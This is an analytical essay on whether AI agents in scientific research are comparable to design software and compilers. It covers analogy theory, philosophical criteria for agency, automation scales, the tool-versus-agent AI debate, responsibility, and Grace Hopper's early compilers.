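# AI in research compared with design software and compilers: where the analogy holds and where it misleads

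## The comparison with design software and compilers, and what it is used to argue

In scientific and engineering research, artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write the code for experiments, run the experiments and sometimes propose them. People disagree about how to describe that contribution, and many compare it with that of older software. An engineer who designs a bridge with computer-aided design (CAD) software is still the engineer, and a programmer who uses a compiler, which turns human-readable code into instructions a processor can run, is still the programmer. By the same reasoning, a person who uses an AI system in research is still the researcher, and the system is not, however much of the work it does.

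Most of the systems discussed here run on language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore answer questions and write code. A language model by itself only produces text. Developers can connect it to tools such as a command line or a web browser and run it in a loop, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. The industry calls such a system an AI agent, whether or not it is an agent in any fuller sense.

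The comparison is easier to assess if we split research into four parts: choosing the question (the goal), choosing how to attack it (the method), doing the work (the execution), and deciding whether the result is right and matters (the judgement). On the usual view, compilers and drawing programs belong to execution, because a person sets the goal and method beforehand and reviews the output afterwards. The comparison relies on this view, though it may not be fair even to compilers.

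### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

The dispute is sharpest over AI research and development, the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on how far AI could automate that work, with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports two readings of what is already happening. Some observers consider using AI tools in a human-driven workflow about as mundane as using modern programming languages instead of machine code, or spreadsheets instead of paper. Others see the early stages of the feedback loop that the computer scientist I. J. Good had in mind in 1964, when he predicted that the first machine more intelligent than people would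 set off an "intelligence explosion".

The two camps interpret the same facts differently. One workshop participant from a leading AI company was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand training environments for future models, far more than he could have made himself. This can be seen as one person getting through more work with a tool, as with a spreadsheet, or as a model making the material that will train its successor. Toner and colleagues do not expect new data to settle the argument soon. What one side considers a bottleneck, the other considers a gap that better tooling will close, and each side already has an explanation for evidence against its view. This is probably a large part of why people fall back on analogies.

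The workshop report also divides research tasks between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and set priorities, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. The AI systems of the time seemed most useful for engineering, especially coding. This division of roles roughly separates choosing goals and methods from carrying them out, but both roles involve judgement. The report assigns "interpreting unexpected results" to the scientists and the analysis of results mostly to the engineers.

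Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor have developed the first reading in the most detail, though they would reject the word "mundane". Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts AI in a class with electricity and the internet and describes it as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They mean this as a description of present AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. The three need different kinds of support. Evidence that a system picks its own steps counts against the description, but it does not refute a recommendation about how to build and use such systems.

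Narayanan's keynote to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), makes the programming comparison in nearly pure form. He argues that since the days of machine code, successive waves of better tools have each raised programmers' productivity nearly tenfold, while employment in software engineering has grown roughly 10,000-fold. In his view, coding agents continue this trend. He compares the knowledge worker to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the heavy lifting. He also divides software work into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering it, which includes understanding the code well enough to be accountable for it. He argues that AI compresses only the execution, which was maybe a third of the work to begin with.

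The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to using past technologies as the reference class for AI. AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but it does not follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. The logic seems right. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, which is evidence about how factories change but not about what kind of technology they might adopt next. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this objection in a guide published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2025. They say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. Their case rests on the long causal chain between what AI can do and what happens in society, with many points at which people can intervene.

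Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, holds the opposite view. "AI is not a tool. AI is work," he said in an October 2025 keynote (transcript, *NVIDIA at GTC October*, 2025). He counts Excel, Word and web browsers as tools because people use them, whereas an AI system uses tools itself. In his examples, the coding assistant Cursor uses a code editor, and the software in a robotaxi is a chauffeur that uses the car. Huang had a commercial reason to say so, since the market for work is far larger than the software market, which he put at about a trillion dollars.

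The publisher Tim O'Reilly replied that Huang's test is far too broad. *Jet Planes for the Mind* (O'Reilly, 2025) points out that the Amazon website searches a catalogue of millions of items, calls one program to work out the tax and another to take the payment, and sends instructions to warehouse robots and drivers. It does work that people once did, and it uses tools to do it. O'Reilly told Big Think in an interview that software was doing work long before AI. This is a good answer to Huang, but it also weakens the claim that software has only ever been a tool. O'Reilly does not quite make that claim. He thinks software has always straddled the boundary between being a tool and doing work, and he grants that Amazon's site follows predetermined paths while AI can cope with more novel situations.

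O'Reilly calls AI a "tool" because people still initiate, evaluate and supervise the work. In terms of the four parts, they keep the goal and the judgement. He concedes that an AI system makes independent choices about how to do what it is told, which gives it some of the method. A drawing program of the kind used in the comparison has none of the method, so even O'Reilly, who defends the tool view, has moved some distance from it. He was writing in November 2025 about systems whose results in software development he called mixed.

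### Five conclusions from one comparison

People use the comparison to argue about at least five things, and an example of each shows how different they are.

- Credit: nobody lists a compiler as co-author of a program, so nobody should list a language model as co-author of a paper.
- Responsibility: an engineer answers for a faulty drawing whichever program drew it, so a researcher answers for a faulty result whichever AI system produced it.
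- Control: a crane lifts more than any person could and still puts the load where the operator wants it, so a very capable AI system can stay under direction too.
- Jobs and skills: better programming languages went along with more programmers, so coding agents will not empty the profession.
- Pace of progress: compilers saved an enormous amount of labour and no runaway acceleration followed, so none will follow from AI.

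Some writers take one of these for granted while they argue about another. Toner and colleagues are mainly concerned with pace and control, but they would also like companies to track the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. That measure only makes sense if an AI system can receive credit, and nobody seems to keep a similar figure for design software.

A profession could grow, as programming did, while its members lost the skills they need to check the machine's work. In Inframethodology's *Calculators, Screwdrivers, and Other Tools*, a writing teacher takes up the objection that asking what a mathematics student can do without a calculator is like asking what a carpenter can do without a screwdriver. The teacher replies that this is a reasonable thing to ask about a carpenter, since an apprentice should be able to pick out the right boards and judge rough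 dimensions by eye. Teachers of quantitative methods tell of students who do not notice that a spreadsheet's answer is wrong by three orders of magnitude. The question of what users must be able to do unaided therefore applies even to simple tools, and with AI it applies to nearly every academic skill at once.

Claims about pace can also refer to different things. Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would follow the pattern of past technologies, because how fast things change depends on adoption, and adoption depends on people and organisations. This claim is about change in the wider world, and progress inside a laboratory could still be very fast. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan allows that self-improvement could soon bring large gains in the speed and efficiency of models. O'Reilly's own comparison is about the time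 that a single worker saves. He guesses that moving from assembly language (a thin layer over machine code) to compiled languages may have saved about as much time as moving from handwritten to AI-written Python. If he is right, AI is not unusual as a labour-saving device, but the comparison doesn't settle whether the savings compound.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat the economic and safety arguments as largely independent in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, and they call it coherent to accept one without the other.

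### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. Because the two are known to be alike in some respects, the target plausibly shares a further feature of the source. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments as a table with one column for each case. The rows fall into three groups, named with terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that the two cases share, and the negative analogy consists of their known differences. The neutral analogy consists of the features of the source that are not yet known to have or lack a counterpart in the target, and the argument's conclusion always concerns one of these.

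The number of features two things share does not measure the strength of an analogy between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", among swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", among line segments: everything stands in the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if it holds between a first thing and a second, and between the second and a third, it holds between the first and the third. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to think congruent line segments do.

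Hesse therefore also required a causal link, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be carried over. She ruled out any analogy in which the source and target are known to differ in something essential. For example, the theory of heat conduction developed from an analogy with fluid flow. By her standard, that analogy failed once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

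What counts as "essential", however, depends on the conclusion being drawn. Paul Bartha, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, built his own 2010 account around this point. It requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the conclusion, and no critical disanalogy, meaning a known difference that would break that connection in the target. In one of his geometric examples, the square has the largest area among rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. To judge this suggestion, one asks whether anything the proof about rectangles depends on is known to be missing in three dimensions, rather than listing the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes.

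For software, an explanation of why the older program had its effect takes the place of the proof. Each of the five conclusions needs its own explanation.

### A worked example: responsibility and pace

In the table, CAD software is the source of the analogy and an AI agent that runs experiments is the target. The table relates four features to two of the conclusions, that the user remains responsible and that progress will not speed up.

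| Feature | CAD software | AI agent in research | Bears on responsibility | Bears on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides to use it and acts on the result | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The program has no licence to lose and no money for damages | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A competent user can check the output | Usually | Often, with growing difficulty | Yes | Yes, because checking takes time |
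| People still supply goal, method and judgement | On the usual view | In dispute | Partly | Yes |

An engineer answers for a drawing that software produced because she chose to rely on the program, she could check its output, she put the design into use, and nobody can discipline or fine the program in her place. The first two reasons also apply fairly well to a researcher who uses an AI agent.

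The analogy is weakest on whether the user can check the work. A line of British cases described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters to legal responsibility. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable for a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court extended the principle by analogy to a firm whose negligent repair caused a lift to fall. The principle did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. If responsibility depends on the chance to examine, the analogy with CAD holds only to the extent that the researcher can examine the agent's work. Toner and colleagues write that researchers already find it hard to understand the outputs of AI systems fully, and they expect less legible output and less time for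 review as automation grows. The claim that "the user remains responsible" therefore has good support when people can check the work. When they cannot, there may still be reasons to hold the user responsible, but the comparison with design software is no longer one of them.

The same shared features do almost nothing for the conclusion about pace. That a person pressed the button and will answer for the result is compatible with any speed whatever. What matters is how much of the whole process the machine takes over, and Amdahl's law gives the arithmetic. If a program takes over a share *p* of the work and does that share *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

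$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If the program does its share almost instantly, so that *p*/*s* is close to zero, the speedup depends on how large that share is. At a third of the work, Narayanan's rough figure for software, the whole process goes 1.5 times faster. At 90% it goes 10 times faster and at 99% it goes 100 times faster, though the same person can sign the same report in all three cases.

Toner and colleagues describe an "expanding pie" model in which AI takes over task after task, while researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that only people can make. In this scenario, people stay central to the research, and it may still move very rapidly.

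Anyone who wants to use the CAD comparison to show that progress will not speed up therefore needs a different explanation from the source. The most likely one is that drawing programs left the goal, the method and the judgement to people, and that these continued to determine the speed of progress. That is a reasonable explanation of what happened with drawing programs, but whether AI systems will leave the same parts to people belongs to the neutral analogy, and only evidence about AI systems can settle it.

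## Criteria for calling a system an agent and not an instrument

To tell whether AI systems leave the method and the judgement to people, we need criteria for calling a system an agent. Roughly, an instrument carries out a step whose goal and method a person has fixed, while an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and changes them in response to what happens. Few writers on the subject would object to this as a start, but they disagree about how much choosing and changing is enough, and about whether an agent must also meet other conditions, such as having goals that nobody else supplied.

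Some of the disagreement arises because people start from different examples. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers have mostly taken human intentional action as their model, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. Computer scientists and some cognitive scientists start instead with thermostats and single cells. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, takes up another question, whether agency is a real characteristic of certain systems or only something that observers ascribe to them.

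### Programs that keep running

In the mid-1990s, laboratories and companies, including IBM and Apple, each had their own definition of a software agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about ten of these definitions and suspected that each writer had generalised from the examples they had in mind. They repeatedly asked whether a payroll program would qualify. The leading AI textbook defined an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment and acting on it. A payroll program meets that definition, as does every other program with an input and an output.

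Under their own, narrower definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails to qualify for two reasons. Its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. Whether a program qualifies can depend on how it runs, even when the task is the same. A spell checker that goes through a finished document fails for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that monitors typing and corrects errors as they occur might well qualify.

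A language model that answers one question and stops fails this test, as the payroll program does. If a developer connects the same model to a command line and runs it in a loop, the model passes because its commands change the files it will read next.

A thermostat meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, an awkward result that they accept as a risk of having a definition at all. They concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful until one adds further properties, such as learning or planning. They also count goals that a designer has built into a program as the program's own.

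### Goals that belong to the system

On a stricter view, a goal that somebody else built in is not the system's own. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, be the active source of its interaction with them, and regulate that activity by norms. They combine these conditions by defining agency as "an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its coupling with its environment" and helps sustain itself by doing so. Their model case is a proto-cell, a very simple chemical system that maintains itself. It falls apart if it takes in too little or lets out too much, so things can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone is watching.

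The definition does not require life. The later *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces a single line of development from self-maintaining proto-cells to human autonomy. It argues that such systems, which exist only while they keep themselves away from equilibrium, have their own form of causation.

An AI agent that plans and runs a month of experiments fails this test, because the success of the experiments does not itself keep it running. A company may withdraw models that perform badly, but then the company is doing the regulating. A system that earned the money for its own computing time, and changed its behaviour when funds ran low, would begin to qualify. The strict view gives a reason for the common feeling that a machine has no stake in the result. It is much less useful for deciding who chose a study's method, because a proto-cell passes the test while an AI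 agent that plans experiments fails it.

### What the observer can see

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, are less strict about goals but define the required behaviour more exactly. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, their term for the set of features an observer chooses to look at.

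As a result, one program can be an agent at one level and not at another. Suppose a program plays noughts and crosses and, after each loss, becomes less likely to repeat the moves that led to it. Someone who watches only the games will see the rules of play change, while someone who reads the code will see a fixed rule for adjusting the odds. Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence, though *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter about their work, finds difficulties in all three criteria. One difficulty is surely that a system would become less of an agent as its owners came to understand it better. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the level depends on the purpose, and that a researcher who supervises an AI system has to deal with its behaviour and seldom with its code.

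In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett's only criterion for agency is whether we can predict a system well by supposing that it has beliefs and desires and does what would serve them. Nobody predicts a chess program from its circuits, but assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win works very well. Dennett raises the objection that one could also say a lectern believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. He replies that this adds nothing to what we could already predict about a heavy piece of furniture. Ascribing beliefs and desires to a thermostat helps only a little more, and he accepts it as the limiting case.

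In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue against a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, which counts a system as an agent if its behaviour has a shorter description once we assume an objective. Their counterexample is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock does what something that wanted to stop the water would do, and in their view the criterion fails because it considers only what a system actually does. To tell the rock from an agent, we have to ask what it would have done if the pipe had been wider.

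### Whether it would have acted differently

"Discovering Agents" defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A policy is a rule for choosing an action given the available information. The paper's worked example is a mouse.

The mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. There is ice on the ground, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

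$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The first term is for when the mouse keeps its footing and the cheese is on the right, and the second is for when it slips and the cheese is on the left. With the numbers given, the total is 0.70 for setting off to the right, compared with 0.30 for setting off to the left. The experimenter now changes the ice and the cheese one at a time, leaving each change in place for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it.

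| Ice: chance *p* of going as intended | Cheese: chance *q* that it is on the right | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No difference |

A mouse that switches to the left in the second and third rows is adapting to the consequences of its choice, which a rock on the ice would not do. The last row tests this because *p* is 0.5, so the choice has no influence on where the mouse lands. If the mouse now stops responding to the position of the cheese, its earlier responses must have been for the sake of the consequences.

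The same kind of check separates the mouse's goals from the things it uses to reach them. If the experimenter makes the cheese equally likely on both sides (*q* = 0.5), the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting the cheese, and it stops responding to changes in the ice. So the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these checks into a procedure that uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. They prove that the labels are correct under strong assumptions, for example that agents always choose what is best for them and never switch between equally good options without a reason.

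The test's result depends on where we draw the system's boundary, even for simple machines. Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat still switches the heater on when the room gets cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Had the designers known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues treat systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards, in the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce different behaviour. The finished policy generally is not, because it can no longer change after training.

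Taken literally, this criterion counts against today's AI agents, since their developers usually stop adjusting the language model before anyone uses it. But a system built around a fixed model can still adapt. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that works out the hidden rules of a business database by changing a field and looking for changes that it did not make itself. If changing the quantity in an order also changes the total, the agent records a rule connecting the two. When the database's rules change, the agent edits its list of rules while the language model stays the same. The model alone fails the test, but it comes much closer to passing when combined with the list. However, the experiment shows only that the system's predictions adapt, because in the final stage the agent answers questions from the finished list and does not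 act on the database.

An AI agent that reads an error message and tries another command can be described as changing its policy or, equally well, as following a single fixed policy that takes the error message as an input. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes, and nothing in the machine itself determines that choice. A scientist can be redescribed in the same way, because her choices are also, in principle, a function of everything that has happened to her so far, perhaps with some randomness added. So the objection that an AI agent "only runs a frozen function" does not show that it differs from her in this respect.

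Assessing a compiler together with the process that created it supports the view that it is a tool, because programmers carried out that process and any agency the combination has comes from them. The process that creates a language model, however, is largely automatic. People choose the data and rewards, but they do not write the resulting behaviour.

### The criteria applied to five machines

The thermostat entries for Franklin and Graesser and for Kenton and colleagues come from their own papers. The other entries in the table come from applying the definitions to an ordinary example of each machine. The design optimiser is a program that searches for, say, the lightest bracket that will carry a given load.

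| System | Franklin and Graesser: senses and acts over time | Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous, adaptable | Dennett: easier to predict as goal-seeking | Barandiaran and colleagues: sustains itself by its own norms | Kenton and colleagues: adapts if its actions have other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, it waits for a stimulus | Barely | No | Only together with its designers |
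| Compiler | No, it runs once and stops | No | Hardly | No | Only together with its authors |
| Autopilot | Yes | Usually not, its rules are fixed | Yes | No | Only if it can relearn the controls in flight |
| Design optimiser | Only if its simulator counts as its environment | Depends on the level | Yes | No | Yes, for effects that its simulator includes |
| AI agent | Yes, while the loop runs | Yes, if the level includes its stored notes | Yes | No | Often, if the system includes its notes; not the fixed model alone |

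The thermostat and the design optimiser get almost opposite results on the first and last criteria. A thermostat is in constant contact with its room but cannot cope if the heater starts to work backwards. A design optimiser has no contact with the world while it runs, but it will propose a thicker bracket if an engineer enters a weaker metal into the simulator. If the factory receives weaker metal and nobody updates the simulator, the optimiser will propose the same bracket as before. People who rely on one of these criteria will therefore call some systems agents that people who rely on the other call mechanisms.

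The compiler counts as an instrument on almost every criterion, and the AI agent counts as an agent on every criterion except self-maintenance. This is fairly good evidence that a compiler is the wrong comparison for deciding who chooses the steps. It is weaker evidence that AI agents are no longer instruments in any practical sense, because the autopilot and the design optimiser have several of the same features and hardly anyone hesitates to call them tools.

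Which column matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. For control, adaptation is probably the most important, because a system that looks for another route when blocked is harder to contain than one that halts. For pace, the main factor is how long the system can keep going without a person, and whether it maintains itself as a cell does is irrelevant.

Under one well-known usage, the answer in every row would be "yes". The sociologist Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to how events go is an actor, including hammers and kettles, because hitting a nail with a hammer and hitting it without one are different activities. Andrew Pickering, another sociologist of science, described laboratory work as a back-and-forth in which scientists try something, the apparatus resists, and they adjust. These ideas help counter the assumption that instruments leave research unchanged.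 They cannot settle whether an AI agent is more than an instrument, because this usage already counts instruments, including compilers, as actors. Pickering still distinguished people from apparatus, because he thought that people have plans and intentions in a way that apparatus does not.

### Degrees of automation

A yes-or-no answer to whether an autopilot is an agent is not very informative, so many engineers prefer scales. The standard ten-level scale comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At higher levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At the fifth level, it carries out its chosen action if the person approves, and at the sixth, it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. At the seventh, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the tenth,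 it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

An AI agent's level on this scale can change when its user changes a setting. A coding agent is at about the fifth level when it asks for permission before each command, and at about the seventh when the user lets it run overnight and reads a summary in the morning. The level therefore depends on how a person uses the agent as well as on the agent itself.

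A later version of the scale also distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, uses the scale to separate tools from agents. His examples of tools are compilers, programs that check code for errors, and autocomplete, which support a task that a person is carrying out. An agent accepts an intent, plans and carries out a course of action, and returns candidate results for review. Alenezi argues that such systems automate all four functions to a high degree at once, and the theory predicts that this arrangement places the heaviest burden on the supervisor. Calling these systems tools tends to hide that burden. More automation in a drawing program usually leaves the user with less to do, but a person who supervises an agent has to judge plans and results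 that she had no part in producing.

In 2023 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed four marks that make an algorithmic system more or less agentic.

- Underspecification: how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- Goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if it were pursuing a particular objective.
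- Long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over a long period.

Of the four marks of an agent, the ability to take underspecified instructions is the most relevant to research. An instruction is underspecified when many different results would satisfy it, so whoever carries it out must choose among them. "Find out why the model fails on long inputs" leaves open what to measure, what to compare and when to stop, so a system given this instruction must choose much of the method as well as carry it out. The four marks vary independently. A thermostat acts on its room with no person in between but plans nothing. A design optimiser pursues an objective, but its drawings have no effect until somebody builds from them. An AI agent with access to a computing cluster can rate fairly high on all four.

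*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts scientific AI systems into four levels by what they leave for people to do. At the lowest level, called the computational oracle, a scientist defines a task, a model makes predictions and the scientist interprets them. At the second, a person supplies the hypothesis, and the system carries out a set stage of the work and then returns control. At the third, the system goes through the whole cycle of hypothesis, experiment, analysis and revision, while people set broad directions and check the discoveries. The fourth, which the paper treats as a future prospect, would be a system that invents new instruments, methods or conceptual frameworks.

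They also give a formula for each level. A first-level model minimises its error on a fixed set of data, while a third-level agent maximises the information that it expects to gain about a changing set of hypotheses over an unlimited time. The formula describes an ideal, and nobody establishes that a system has reached the third level by showing that it behaves in this way. The survey nevertheless places several existing systems there. In terms of the four parts of research, the second level hands over execution, and the third hands over the method as well, with some of the goal and the judgement. (Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5 grades individual research tasks by a similar idea.)

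In *Quo Vadis?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) draws a related distinction between AI assistants, which react to requests, and AI agents, which break a complex objective into parts and coordinate the work on them. He treats the two as points on a continuum, and says that in some settings the scientist's role can shrink to defining the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That is a large reduction, though defining the objective is still a substantial responsibility.

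### Whether a system can be autonomous if people set its problems

Some people think the deciding criterion is who set the objective. They argue that because a person set the problem, the system is a tool and the person is the scientist, however many steps the system works out for itself.

The formal descriptions that engineers use make it easier to see what is at issue. In *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), which is about research in cosmology, an agent consists of a language model, the information it receives and the tools it can use. At each step *t* the system draws an action from a probability distribution:

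$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid G, T, C_{t-1})$$

Here *π* is the policy, *G* the high-level goal, *T* the tools and *C* the context so far. Everything to the right of the bar is fixed when the system selects an action, so the goal is given at each step. The system forms *G* itself, but from a research problem and a dataset it receives at the start. The formula would be the same if a person had written *G* in full, or if it described a postdoctoral researcher working on somebody else's grant.

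*AI Can't Do Science…And Neither Can Other Humans*, a blog post by 4gravitons, responds to a remark on Twitter that AI cannot in principle do science because it "is not autonomous" and does not come up with its own problems. 4gravitons thinks the remark is probably fair for the systems of the time if it means only that AI is bad at finding good new problems. But the words "in principle" suggest a stronger claim, that a tool can never be autonomous because people always bring the problems to it.

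4gravitons replies that a short second program running the model in a loop is enough to turn a question-answerer into an actor. This refutes the idea that a language model can only answer questions, but it does not show that the resulting system acts well. A loop around a weak model will mostly produce a long series of mistakes.

The defender can answer that a person wrote the loop and had a purpose in doing so. 4gravitons allows that this may describe current systems, but considers what else the argument would imply. If someone tells a system to do "good physics" and it arrives at hypotheses that person had never thought of, it is odd to say that it is only solving that person's problem. A physicist may fill a child's life with physics until the child becomes a physicist too, and we do not consider the child the parent's instrument. Voters elect representatives, who fund agencies, which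 pay scientists to work on problems the agencies like. If getting one's goals from others rules out autonomy, hardly any working scientist is autonomous.

I think this argument works against the strong form of the claim, but it leaves out two differences. First, goals vary in how specific they are. "Do good physics" leaves nearly everything open, while "find the dose at which this compound stops the cells from dividing" leaves open only the method, and most instructions people give AI systems today are closer to the second. Second, the child can give up physics, and a scientist can tell the funding agency that its question is a bad one. Whether an AI system can drop or revise a goal, and whether its owners would let it, are separate questions from whether somebody gave it the goal. We can answer them by looking at particular cases, which we can't do for a claim about what is true "in principle".

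### Tool AI and agent AI

The loop also bears on an older disagreement about whether people should build agents at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that a very capable AI could remain a tool. It would work out which action best served a given purpose, then show a person its answer, its reasoning and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and carry out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. He thought building tools was both the more natural way to build software and the safer one.

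The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that AI tools would become agents. He argued that having a person read and approve every step is slow and expensive, so anyone who lets the system act will outcompete those who do not. He also argued that agents would be better at thinking, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to go on computing will learn more than one that waits for someone to make these choices.

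They agree fairly closely on the distinction, which falls at about the fifth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer begins to carry out its own recommendation. The main question is whether people can keep systems below that level when doing so means giving something up. Events so far have mostly supported Gwern's position. Jedlička notes that research assistants from several companies have already taken on some of the functions of agents. Gwern's economic argument is particularly strong in research, where carrying out the work takes so much of the time that a tool that only gives advice leaves most of the possible saving unrealized.

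That does not make Karnofsky's proposal incoherent, since an institution can require a human decision at certain points and accept the delay. But the person has to actually make the decision. If someone approves several hundred commands a day without reading most of them, the system is in practice an agent, even if it is officially a tool.

### Why an agent need not be responsible or an author

Franklin and Graesser point out that "agent" commonly means either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent is both. When someone acts on another person's behalf, responsibility often falls on that other person, so calling an AI system an agent is no reason to think it must answer for its work.

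Floridi and Sanders deliberately separate moral agency from responsibility. They argue that an artificial system can be a moral agent, in the sense that its actions can do good or evil, without free will, mental states or responsibility. Many philosophers would not call such a system a moral agent. On the standard conception that Brey (2014) sets out, moral agents can reason about right and wrong, others expect them to meet moral standards, and they are responsible for what they do and accountable for the consequences. Brey concludes that only adult, rational human beings seem to qualify. The two accounts use the term differently, but a machine is not responsible under either one merely because it chooses its own steps. Similarly, a dog is an agent by every criterion in the table, but its owner is held responsible if it bites someone.

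Adaptation makes it harder to hold the designer responsible. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether a system that rewrites its own program could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for what it does. The more a system changes after release, the less its designer can foresee, and we blame designers largely because they could have foreseen the harm. If the designer is less responsible, the rest of the responsibility may fall on whoever decided to run the system or failed to supervise it, and not necessarily on the machine. There may also be harm for which nobody is properly answerable, which is a reason to decide in advance who will answer for a system's work.

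Even among people, being an agent does not guarantee authorship. A technician who carries out every experiment in a study is an agent by any definition, but she may still not be listed as an author, because journals and patent offices have their own rules about who contributed the ideas and who can take responsibility for them.

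## Compilers: what they took over, and whether language models do the same

A compiler counts as an instrument on nearly every criterion of agency, yet Grace Hopper, one of the first people to build one, wrote in *The Education of a Computer* (1952) that "the compiling routine is the programmer". Hopper was a mathematician who helped to program the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer. The comparison with AI relies on everyone agreeing that a compiler is not a programmer, so it matters what she meant and why few people would say it now.

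### What the first compilers took over

Hopper pictured calculation as a production line. At first a mathematician did the arithmetic by hand, with tables. The computer took over the arithmetic, and the mathematician became a programmer who translated each problem into the machine's code. That soon became dull too, and managers noticed what it cost. Her remedy was a catalogue of subroutines (short, tested pieces of program for operations such as taking a sine) and a compiling routine that put them together, so that the programmer could go back to being a mathematician.

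One of her examples is the formula *y* = e^(−*x*²) sin *cx*. The mathematician breaks it into steps: square *x*, take the exponential of minus the result, multiply *x* by *c*, take the sine, and multiply the two answers. For each step he writes down the code of a subroutine and the numbers of its inputs and outputs. The compiling routine finds the subroutines on tape, adjusts their addresses to fit their places in the program, and adds the instructions that carry each result to the next step. So Hopper used "the programmer" to mean whoever did this clerical work. A person still chose the formula and divided it into steps.

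Hopper expected compilers to go further, and described a second kind of routine that would work out the formulas for a function's derivatives. But in a talk three years later, *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (Hopper, 1955), she listed the stages of solving a problem, from analysis through coding and debugging to evaluation, and said the computer could not help with the analysis.

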